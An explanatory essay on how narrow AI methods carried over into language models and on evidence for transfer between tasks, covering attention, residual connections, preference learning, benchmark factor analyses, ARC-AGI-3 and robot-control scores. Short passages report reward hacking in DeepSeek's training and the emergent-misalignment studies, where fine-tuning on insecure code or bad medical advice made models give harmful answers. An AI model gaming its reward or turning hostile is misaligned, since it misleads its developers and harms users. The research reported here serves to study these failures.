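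In early neural translation systems, an encoder turned the source sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector. The vector had the same length for every sentence, so a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that the fixed length was why such systems did badly on long sentences.

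Their solution was attention. The encoder produces a separate vector for each source word, and before the decoder writes each new word, the network gives every source word j a relevance score e_j. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word j = exp(e_j) / (sum of exp(e_k) over all source words k)

The decoder uses the average of the vectors, weighted in this way. If it is translating "the man" into French, and "the" scores 2 while "man" scores 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The decoder needs information about "man" while it translates "the", because French has several words for "the" and the choice depends on the noun, which here requires "l'".

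Bahdanau and his co-authors trained networks with and without attention on the same data and compared their BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. Longer training brought it to 28.45, but Moses, a conventional translation program, scored 33.30. Much of the remaining gap came from rare words, since the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.15 and Moses 35.63. Rico Sennrich and colleagues soon reduced the rare-word problem by splitting such words into shorter pieces, and LLMs still split text in much the same way.

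In 2014, attention was an improvement to neural machine translation, which had only just caught up with the older statistical approach. But the formula can pick out the relevant items from any list of vectors, whether or not they represent language.

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) kept attention and removed the recurrent networks it had been used with. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time, and each step needs the result of the previous one, so it can't process the thousandth word until it has processed the first 999. In the paper's new architecture, the transformer, every word attends directly to the others, and a computer can process all the words at once during training.

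The new design scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, about two points above the best earlier result. Its English-to-French score is 41.8 in the paper's abstract and 41.0 in the main text. The higher figure would beat every earlier system, but the lower one would fall just short of the 41.29 scored by the best combination of several networks, which took about fifty times as much computation to train.

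The same paper gave some evidence that the transformer was useful beyond translation. Vaswani and his co-authors also trained it to divide English sentences into grammatical phrases. With about 40,000 training sentences and little tuning, it scored 91.3, compared with 88.3 for an earlier network of the kind used for translation and 91.7 for the best comparable system. They also planned to try it on images, audio and video.

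The transformer's decoder was already close to a language model. It predicts each word of the translation from the words before it, so removing the encoder leaves a network for predicting text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that people now often use the encoder or the decoder alone. OpenAI's GPT models use only the decoder.

### Two parts from image recognition

The transformer also contains an idea from image recognition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) examined why networks got worse when engineers added more layers. A network with 18 layers mislabelled 27.94% of test images, while one with 34 layers mislabelled 28.54%. The deeper network also did worse on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause. It could in principle have copied the shallower network and let the extra layers pass their input through unchanged,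 but training did not find that solution.

He and his co-authors added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. If the input is x and the layers compute F(x), the result is

y = F(x) + x

A residual connection adds the input of a group of layers to their output. If the input is 5 and the ideal output is 5.2, the layers only have to learn the difference of 0.2, and to pass the input through unchanged, they only have to output zero. With residual connections, the error of a 34-layer network fell to 25.03%, and a network of 152 layers could learn too. The original transformer had 30 of these connections, and without them or something similar it would be hard to train the much deeper networks in today's LLMs.

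Shortcut connections, which add the input of a few layers to their output, work for any kind of data. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" expected them to help with "non-vision problems" and acknowledged that researchers had long studied them. Image recognition contributed the problem that made shortcuts important more than it contributed the idea.

Training on graphics processors also became standard through image recognition. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described a network with 60 million parameters in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and its error rates were considerably lower than the previous best. Training a network this size takes an enormous number of multiplications, many of them independent of one another. Graphics processors can do these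 at the same time because manufacturers designed them to calculate the colours of many points on a screen at once. Researchers had used them for neural networks before, but this result persuaded many others to do so.

The 2012 network's use of graphics processors carried over to language, but its convolutions, which apply the same small filter to every part of an image, mostly did not. Vaswani and his co-authors built the transformer without convolutions, but they trained it on eight graphics processors and chose a form of attention partly because it used fast matrix multiplication.

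### Learning from human preferences

For reinforcement learning, it is hard to write a formula that scores a backflip or a helpful answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, from Atari games or simulated robots. The people said which clip was better, and a second network learned to predict their choices. If this network gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

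exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have equal predicted scores, a person has an even chance of preferring either one, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%. The learner then practises to raise its predicted scores while people keep comparing new clips. People had to judge less than 1% of its behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

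Developers later replaced the clips with pairs of written answers. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, describes a scoring network that learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model, rather than people, compared the answers in each pair. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training could lead to reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without doing what its developers want.

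This is a weaker example of narrow work carrying over than attention, which solved a problem that had come up in translation. Christiano and his co-authors wanted a way to communicate complex goals to learning systems, partly because of concerns about AI safety. They used games and robots as tests, and were not trying to make better Atari players. Their team included Amodei, who had discussed MIRI's strategy in 2013, and Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence".

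### Methods that stayed with their tasks

Deep Blue ran on 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. They generated moves and evaluated positions by adding up values for thousands of features, such as a rook on a column with no pawns. Together they could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, but hardly any other task uses these calculations, and the chips could not be used for work such as translation. Graphics processors also began as special hardware for games, but they carried over to neural networks, which use the same arithmetic as drawing images.

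Before 2012, many programs for recognising objects used features that people had designed by hand. One well-known method, SIFT, finds distinctive points in an image and describes the area around each with 128 numbers, which record the directions in which the brightness changes. Networks now learn their own features for recognising objects, and SIFT is not part of an LLM. Sutton (2019) wrote in *The Bitter Lesson* that "today all this is discarded", which is a little too strong, since engineers still use SIFT to match photographs of the same building.

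IBM's Watson answered quiz questions in stages. It worked out what kind of answer the clue called for, searched a collection of documents for candidates, scored each candidate with many separate programs and combined the scores. Some LLM products also search for documents before they answer, but this similarity does not show that anyone took the idea from Watson, because people looked things up before answering long before Watson existed. An LLM can answer many of the same questions from what it learned in pretraining, without any of Watson's stages.

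### AlphaGo

AlphaGo had one network that suggested moves and another that estimated who would win, and it used both to guide a search through possible continuations. It learned partly from human games and partly by playing against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from self-play.

Learning from one's own attempts is now an important part of LLM training. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each training question. A program scored them, mainly by checking whether the final answer was right. In training, an answer with score r then counted for

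(r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. During this training, the model's accuracy on a competition for talented high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

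AlphaGo's success showed how far a system could get by learning from its own attempts, but the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero came mostly from elsewhere. It is a simplified form of one that OpenAI researchers tested on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and reinforcement learning is much older than both algorithms. Unlike AlphaGo, R1-Zero had no opponent that improved along with it.

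Tree search did less well, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists it among the researchers' unsuccessful attempts. They divided answers into steps, searched among possible next steps, and tried to train a network to score how promising each partial answer was. One problem was the number of possibilities. A chess player with 30 legal moves at each turn has 810,000 possible sequences of four moves, while a language model that chooses from 100,000 word pieces has 10²⁰ sequences of four. The researchers limited the search at each point, but it could then get stuck on mediocre answers. The scoring network was also hard to train, and the search depended on its scores at every step.

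DeepSeek's researchers cautioned that their failure with tree search did not mean it could not work. Eight months later, *DeepSearch* (2025) described using tree search to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95% on tests of mathematical reasoning, a record for its size, and training took 5.7 times fewer hours on graphics processors. But DeepSeek-R1 is more than 400 times larger, and its developers had run into trouble when they scaled up training. Tree search may still carry over to language, though not as easily as self-generated attempts did.

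### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had ultimately beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His rule might separate the methods that last from those that do not. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, so they add what they know about the task. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and the additions can make it harder to benefit from faster computers. Sutton called this a bitter lesson because the researchers whose methods lost had often been attached to their own understanding of the problem.

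Suppose a method built on expert knowledge scores 70 and gains one point each time computing power doubles, while a simple learning method scores 60 and gains four points per doubling. The simple method catches up after three and a third doublings. If computing power per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, this takes a little under six years on a constant budget. A doctoral student who had to finish in four years would be right to choose the expert method, because it would still score higher at that point.

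Chess is one of Sutton's main examples. Many researchers wanted programs to play with human understanding and were dismayed when Deep Blue won with massive search. He describes a similar outcome in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that included knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

His rule fits the failures above fairly well. SIFT, Watson's stages and Deep Blue's evaluation function all contained a lot of human design. The rule also explains why one line of work on attention faded. *Incorporating Structural Alignment Biases into an Attentional Neural Translation Model* (2016) added assumptions about how the words of two languages line up. The transformer, which LLMs are based on, has none of these assumptions.

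Residual connections let engineers use deeper networks, and the transformer made better use of parallel hardware. Both methods succeeded in helping systems use more computation. Learning from preferences fits this pattern less well because it relies on human judgement, which more computation cannot replace if the aim is to do what people want. However, a network trained to score outputs as people would reduces the amount of human judgement needed, so the system can practise much more than people could supervise.

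Search is a bigger problem for the rule. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Search made excellent use of more computation in Deep Blue for chess and in AlphaGo for Go, but DeepSeek could not get the same benefit from it for language. So a method can improve with computation on one task without being useful on another. Even if Sutton meant the rule to cover only general methods, someone still has to find out which methods are general, often by trying them on other tasks. The rule therefore seems more useful for identifying methods that will not last than for picking ones that will.

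Other evidence for the rule is mixed in quality. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* mentions a review of twenty years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference, which found that they adhered strongly to Sutton's principles. That may show only what researchers chose to work on. The article also describes a comparison in reinforcement learning, in which general techniques for stabilising training did much better than improvements designed for that field. This is closer to a real test, because the researchers compared the two kinds of method on the same tasks.

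### Sutton's criticism of language models

Many people have used the bitter lesson to argue for larger LLMs, but Sutton is sceptical of them. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel asked him whether LLMs were an example of his lesson. Sutton replied that they clearly use massive computation, but they also contain a great deal of human knowledge and may run out of text to learn from. He thought they were in some ways a classic case of the lesson, because adding more human knowledge improves them and so feels good. But he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

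Under the lesson, LLMs could keep winning because of their use of computation or lose because of their dependence on human knowledge. Both explanations are reasonable, but since the lesson fits either result, a forecaster cannot use it to predict which one will happen.

Sutton's criticism of LLMs does not depend on the rule. He argued that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen if they say it. In normal use they get no feedback on whether an answer was right, and they do not change when something unexpected happens. He also thought they have no real goal, because predicting the next word does not affect the world. Patel replied that pretraining could give a model a reasonable starting point for learning from experience, and that models had already reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was different, because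 a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

R1-Zero supports Patel's point that imitating human text can make later learning by trial and error possible. A model that solves 15.6% of problems like these will produce at least one right answer in about 93% of groups of 16, if every attempt has the same independent chance. If its chance were one in a million, nearly all its groups would contain only wrong answers. Every answer in such a group would score the same as the group's average, so the model would learn nothing from it. The trial-and-error training also has a goal, at least in the sense of a score for being right.

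Sutton did not deny that one could start with human knowledge, but he said that in practice this had always turned out badly because people became locked into the human-knowledge approach. DeepSeek's experience is consistent with part of this worry. The researchers gave R1-Zero no human examples of reasoning because they thought such examples might limit what it could discover. It learned to reason well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so they also trained the final model on thousands of more readable examples. These results don't address Sutton's point about what happens after training, when most models' weights stay fixed however often the model is wrong.

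### What the family tree leaves out

Tracing an LLM's methods back to their original papers supports Yudkowsky's claim that a tiny fraction of papers can matter, but it is a poor way to estimate how often narrow work carries over to more general systems. It turns up the papers that mattered and misses the thousands that led nowhere. If five papers supplied the main parts, the success rate might be one in 20 or one in 2,000, depending on how many others there were.

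These examples also cannot show that narrow work is more useful than work aimed directly at general intelligence. Suppose researchers wrote 9,500 papers on narrow tasks and 500 on general intelligence, and five of the narrow papers became parts of LLMs. If both kinds of paper were equally likely to succeed, we would expect about 0.26 successes from the 500 general papers, with a 77% chance of none. Most parts of LLMs may have come from narrow work simply because most research was narrow.

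The translation systems compared with the transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" are a slightly fairer sample, because nobody in 2017 could have chosen them for their later influence on LLMs. Of the five designs, two used convolutions and two were deep recurrent networks, and most LLMs use neither. The fifth was a mixture of experts, which contains many small networks and sends each word to only a few of them. Mixtures of experts are now common in large models, including the one on which DeepSeek built R1. In the 2017 comparison, the mixture of experts scored barely higher than a convolutional system on English-to-French translation, with a BLEU score of 40.56 against 40.46.

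By this count, one design in five carried over into more general systems. But Vaswani and his co-authors also borrowed one of the recurrent systems' methods for splitting words into pieces, so two in five is equally defensible. Five systems are too few for a reliable estimate, and these were among the best translation systems of their time, so the rate for ordinary papers must be much lower.

A fair test would start with the papers and trace their methods into later systems. Researchers could draw a random sample from the main conferences of, say, 2012 to 2017, and a separate sample of work on general intelligence and theory. They would decide in advance which systems to examine and what counts as carrying over, for example whether reuse of a small technique is enough. People who did not know which sample a paper came from would then check whether those systems used its methods. The random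 sample would have to be large, because if one paper in 1,000 has a method that carries over, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none.

The same approach could test Sutton's rule. When he wrote about his examples, he already knew which methods had succeeded. Someone could instead measure how much each method in this year's papers improves with more computation, then publish a prediction of which ones will still be in use in ten years.

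Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only which methods carried over into LLMs. A sceptic can accept that history and still deny that LLMs lead to AGI. If the sceptic is right, the narrow methods became parts of a broader system that also falls short of AGI, but some of them could still be useful in a different system that gets there. An agent of the kind Sutton wants would probably still need fast parallel hardware and a way to train deep networks, so it might use graphics processors and residual connections even if it learned nothing from human text.

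## Whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others

Engineers can reuse a method like attention in a new system, but they may still have to train that system separately on every skill it needs. How much separate training it needs depends on task transfer, the improvement on one task that comes from training on another. If transfer is strong, work on almost any task also helps with the others, and narrow and general intelligence may lie on a continuum after all, a belief that Mitchell counted as a fallacy. If transfer is weak, developers have to train each ability separately, and a high score in mathematics is little evidence of ability in law or biology.

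### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. An invented example shows how researchers measure this. Suppose four models take three tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 60 |

The average on every test is 50. To correlate mathematics with coding, one multiplies each model's distance from 50 on the first test by its distance on the second and adds the results:

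(−30 × −30) + (−10 × 10) + (10 × 30) + (30 × −10) = 800

The squared distances on each test add up to 2,000, so the correlation is 800 / 2,000, or 0.4. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rise exactly in step. The other two pairs of tests also have a correlation of 0.4.

Researchers then ask how much of the variation a single factor can explain. In principal component analysis, they look for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation. Equal weights work best for this table, so the factor amounts to each model's average score, which is 20 for A and 60 for each of the others. The squared distances of all twelve scores from 50 add up to 6,000. If every model got its own average score on all three tests, the squared distances would add up to 3 × (30² + 10² + 10² + 10²), or 3,600. The factor therefore explains 60% of the variation.

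Real benchmarks agree more closely than these invented ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models that took them, and found a median correlation of 0.73. For benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68, and for benchmarks of the same kind it was 0.79. (Epoch's notes on its analysis give these two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

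Because of this agreement, Epoch combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, for example, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27% and one with an ability of 150 should score 73%. A program adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes to best fit the known scores. Researchers can then compare a model tested only on one benchmark with a model tested only on another, as long as other models were tested on both. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Distances on this scale depend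 on the assumptions behind the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, since a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single-number index for each model closely predicted its scores on 39 benchmarks. When Epoch ran a principal component analysis on the same data, the first factor captured about half of the variation. It gave similar weights to tests as different as graduate-level science questions (0.30) and video games (0.27).

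Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained an even higher share, 90%, of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. In tests of people, the corresponding factor, called *g* or general intelligence, typically explains 40% to 60%. Epoch's share may have been lower than Krakauer's because its benchmarks include vision and computer use, while Krakauer's consist only of written questions. Other researchers disagree on the number of factors. Two 2023 studies cited in the *ADELE technical blog* reached different results, with one finding a single general factor and the other finding three.

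### Why a common factor does not prove transfer

In the invented table, the common factor comes entirely from model A, which might just be an old model that is bad at everything. Without A, each pair of tests has a correlation of −0.5, so a model that does better on one test tends to do worse on another. The three remaining models all average 60, so their averages explain none of the differences between them.

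Epoch warns that its own correlations have this problem. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models this far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test, whether or not learning one skill helps with another.

A fairer comparison uses models of about the same age. Krakauer compared eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 on four benchmarks and found that one factor explained 92% of the variation in their scores, so age alone probably does not explain the common factor. Among models released from September 2024 on, one factor explained only 64%. Krakauer suggests that these newer models had begun to specialise, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others better at recalling facts. But there were only four of them, and with four models the first factor must explain at least a third of the variation even if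 the scores are random.

Even models of the same age differ in how much their developers spent on them. A rich company can train a bigger network and buy more training data in mathematics, coding and law. Its model would beat a poorer company's model in all three subjects even if learning one didn't help with the others. Similarly, pupils at a well-funded school may do better in both French and chemistry because the school has good teachers for each.

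The psychologist Godfrey Thomson described another possibility in 1916. Suppose people have 100 small, independent skills, and each test uses 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will have a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6, even though nobody has any general ability. If models are like this, training for one test helps with another only to the extent that both need the same skills.

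Epoch describes two extreme cases, a "deep" world and a "contingent" world. In the deep world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the contingent world, developers must work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

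Epoch found what it calls weak evidence for the contingent world in its second factor, which was only borderline significant. Models with high values on this factor were good at tasks that required operating software but bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding and on models that act for the user. That work had not made these models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

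### Training on mathematics alone

To measure transfer directly, researchers have to change a model's training on one task and test its performance on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it further on only mathematics problems, using two methods.

With supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions. A larger model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. With reinforcement learning, the smaller model learned from its own attempts, as R1-Zero had. The problems were the same in both cases. Huan and colleagues then tested the models on three groups of four benchmarks. These are the average scores, in per cent:

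| Benchmarks | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where this table has 51.0, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Imitation and reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics by similar amounts. On the easier tasks outside mathematics, imitation cut the model's average score by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised it. Huan and colleagues found the same difference between the methods among more than 20 reasoning models trained by others. Most of the models that were good at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other fields, but those trained by reinforcement learning transferred consistently better.

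Much of the average gain came from a few tests. On a planning benchmark, the model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with reinforcement learning and to 68.6 with imitation. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have taught it that much about planning. The original model had only been through pretraining, so either kind of further training may simply have taught it to answer in the form the test requires. Without the planning benchmark, its average on other reasoning was 36.6 before further training, 37.5 after imitation and 46.2 after reinforcement learning.

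The easier tasks have a similar problem. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain outside mathematics by the relative gain in mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the score on questions about a conversation from 10.0 to 28.2, but the score on following instructions only from 69.2 to 70.0. The conversation benchmark accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the relative gain on the easier tasks, mainly because the model started so low on it.

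The coding result is more convincing. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the model's score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it from 29.7 to 21.9. The model had probably already seen a lot of code in pretraining. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to work through a problem and check its steps, which would help with both mathematics and programming. That still counts as transfer, but it might not extend to subjects the model saw less of in pretraining.

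Huan and colleagues argue that imitation did so much damage because the model has to reproduce somebody else's text word by word, which pulls it away from what it already knows. In reinforcement learning, the model only comes to prefer some of its own answers to others. To test this explanation, they measured how far the network's internal activity moved during training. On mathematics problems, it moved by 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. But on tasks that need little reasoning, it moved by almost the same distance, 36.9 units against 38.2, even though the model trained by reinforcement learning improved on these tasks and the one trained by imitation got much worse. The size of the movement therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

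These results show that the amount of transfer depends on the training method, so nobody can predict it from the choice of task alone. The controlled experiment used one fairly small model and one set of problems, so the results do not show how much transfer developers get from training the largest models.

### Insecure code and bad behaviour

Training on a narrow task can also cause unwanted behavior on other tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions too. The effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. After training on 6,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected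 set of questions unrelated to code.

The researchers found that training models on secure code did not have the same effect, and neither did training them on insecure code when the request explained that it was for teaching. Without that explanation, the insecure code seems to have changed the model's general standard for how to treat people, because giving someone unsafe code without a warning is harmful, while showing it to a class is not. Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical advice, even in a model with only half a billion parameters, so the effect is not specific to code.

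Emergent misalignment is good evidence that a model does not learn each task separately, but weaker evidence that skills transfer. A model that becomes hostile in conversation has not gained a new ability, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as an erosion of earlier safety training. If that is right, the narrow training weakened earlier training that already covered every topic. Improving a model's legal reasoning by training it on mathematics would require building an ability, which is probably harder than eroding one.

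### Unfamiliar games

Experiments like these test models on kinds of task that appear in their pretraining data. ARC Prize, a foundation that sets tests of machine intelligence, tries to avoid this with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. The player starts without knowing the rules or the aim, and has to explore, infer how the game works and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a system that finds the solution by trying everything scores low.

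When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on one version and 99.9% on another. The versions differed in their harness, the program that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes a long history, using features that OpenAI designed.

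OpenAI had already found that memory made a large difference when it tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the earliest moves once the record of the game grew past 175,000 characters. With OpenAI's settings, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

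Memory mattered more than reasoning for Astra. ARC Prize tested it at several levels of effort, and it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off. That is 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness with reasoning set to maximum, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The harness did not give Astra the games' rules, so the ability to work them out must have come largely from the model. The score on the Provider Adapter is therefore the better measure of whether its training prepared it for unfamiliar games. But deciding what to remember is also part of intelligence. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and by that standard Astra still had some way to go. People would also do worse if they could remember only a page of notes between moves, but they don't need a company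 to design a memory system for them.

Comparisons over time should use the same harness. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did so, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

Comparisons with people also need care, because although people can solve all the games, OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester would have scored only 48% on the public ones. On the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

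These results are strong evidence against the idea that a language model can only do things that were already demonstrated in its training text. It is less clear what they show about transfer from ordinary training, because the games were new to Astra but the type of game may not have been. ARC Prize has published 25 examples, and any developer could have made thousands of similar games for a model to practise on. Outsiders do not know whether Astra's training included such games. Its score shows transfer from some puzzle games to others if it trained on many of them, and something much closer to general learning if it trained on none.

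People can also build part of the solution into the system around the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho as scoring 100% on the public games in July, two months before Astra's results, but ARC Prize leaves it to readers to check such entries. Tycho can have a second component write a program that imitates the game, and it tests that program against what happens in the game. Its designers chose this strategy, so some of the intelligence was theirs. Voss makes the same objection to narrow AI in general.

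ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. They are closed tasks in Dreyfus's sense, even though the player has to discover the rules.

### Uneven ability

If a single ability governed everything, two models that were about equally good at programming should also be about equally good at most other things. A later model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, makes this easy to check. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these scores, in per cent, for long programming tasks and for controlling a simulated robot with two arms:

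| Model | Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | Robot control (RoboDojo) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5 | 29.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9 | 64.9 |

Astra scored nine points higher than Fable 5.1 at programming but hardly any higher with the robot. Fable 5.2 scored only four points higher than Astra at programming but more than twice as high with the robot. General ability does not seem to explain this jump, and Anthropic may have done some work aimed at robots.

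Anthropic's account suggests more transfer. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes the company's claim that Fable 5.2 is much better at controlling robots "even for robotics tasks on which it has never explicitly been trained". This could mean that the model learned about robots from text and images alone, or that it trained on some robot tasks and then managed others, which would be a much smaller achievement. Either way, Bakshi's claim that advances in language models have not improved robot control now looks doubtful. But the result falls short of Bakshi's stricter test of proportional improvement, because Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 far more at controlling the robot than at programming.

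Ability can be uneven within a single job too. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick concluded that Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI by a limited definition, which was being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. But he found that it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These gaps were harder for him to describe than those of earlier models, because they were no longer simple mistakes and invented facts.

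Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think we should expect machines to find different things easy than people do, because a machine's design and history differ from a brain's. One of their examples is a program that recognises objects reliably until someone changes a picture in a way that no human eye can see. People fall for optical illusions, which would seem ridiculous to a creature that did not, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence, yet critics often take a program's failures as proof that it never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that one impressive success proves just as little as one such failure, so an above-average score on an IQ test does not show that a language model has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

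They then reject any single scale of intelligence, partly because a scale loses a lot of information when different abilities are only weakly related. This is a good reason not to rank a language model against a person or an octopus, but a weaker reason not to rank language models against one another, because their scores on different benchmarks are strongly related.

Uneven ability shows that transfer between tasks is incomplete, but some transfer may still occur. Training a model on programming could improve it somewhat at every task and still improve it far more at programming.

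### Why laboratories train so many skills separately

A more practical objection is that AI companies still pay for separate data and practice environments for particular industries. If learning were really general, training a model on a few subjects would be enough for it to perform well on the rest. Epoch considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than the pattern it found in Claude's scores.

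But Epoch also notes that companies might spend this money even if reinforcement learning transferred very well. Suppose there are 100 skills, and training in one raises that skill by 10 points and each of the others by 0.1. A company that pays for training in all 100 raises every skill by 19.9 points, of which 9.9 come from transfer. If it skips the training in law, its model gains only 9.9 points in law, and customers who need legal work will go to a competitor. The company will therefore pay for training in every skill, although about half of its progress comes from transfer. We can infer from its spending that direct training is worth the price, but we can infer little about how much the model would have learned without it.

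Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions that no model has seen, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. They should if training on some tasks broadly improves performance on others. But outsiders who do not know what a model was trained on cannot tell what is unusual for it. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so a collection of unusual benchmarks would probably make transfer look weaker than it is.

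A developer could get a clearer answer by leaving something out on purpose. It would make two copies of a pretrained model and give them the same further training, except that one copy would get no legal tasks and would do more of everything else instead. The share of the improvement in law that transfer can supply is then

(score without legal training − score before) / (score with legal training − score before)

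If the model scored 30 before, 70 with legal training and 60 without it, the share would be 30/40, or 75%. A share near 100% would point to the deep world and a share near zero to the contingent one. The developer should pick several subjects at random before it starts, because it could otherwise choose ones close to the rest of the training. It should also repeat the experiment with models of different sizes. If the share grows as models get bigger, separate training will matter less over time.

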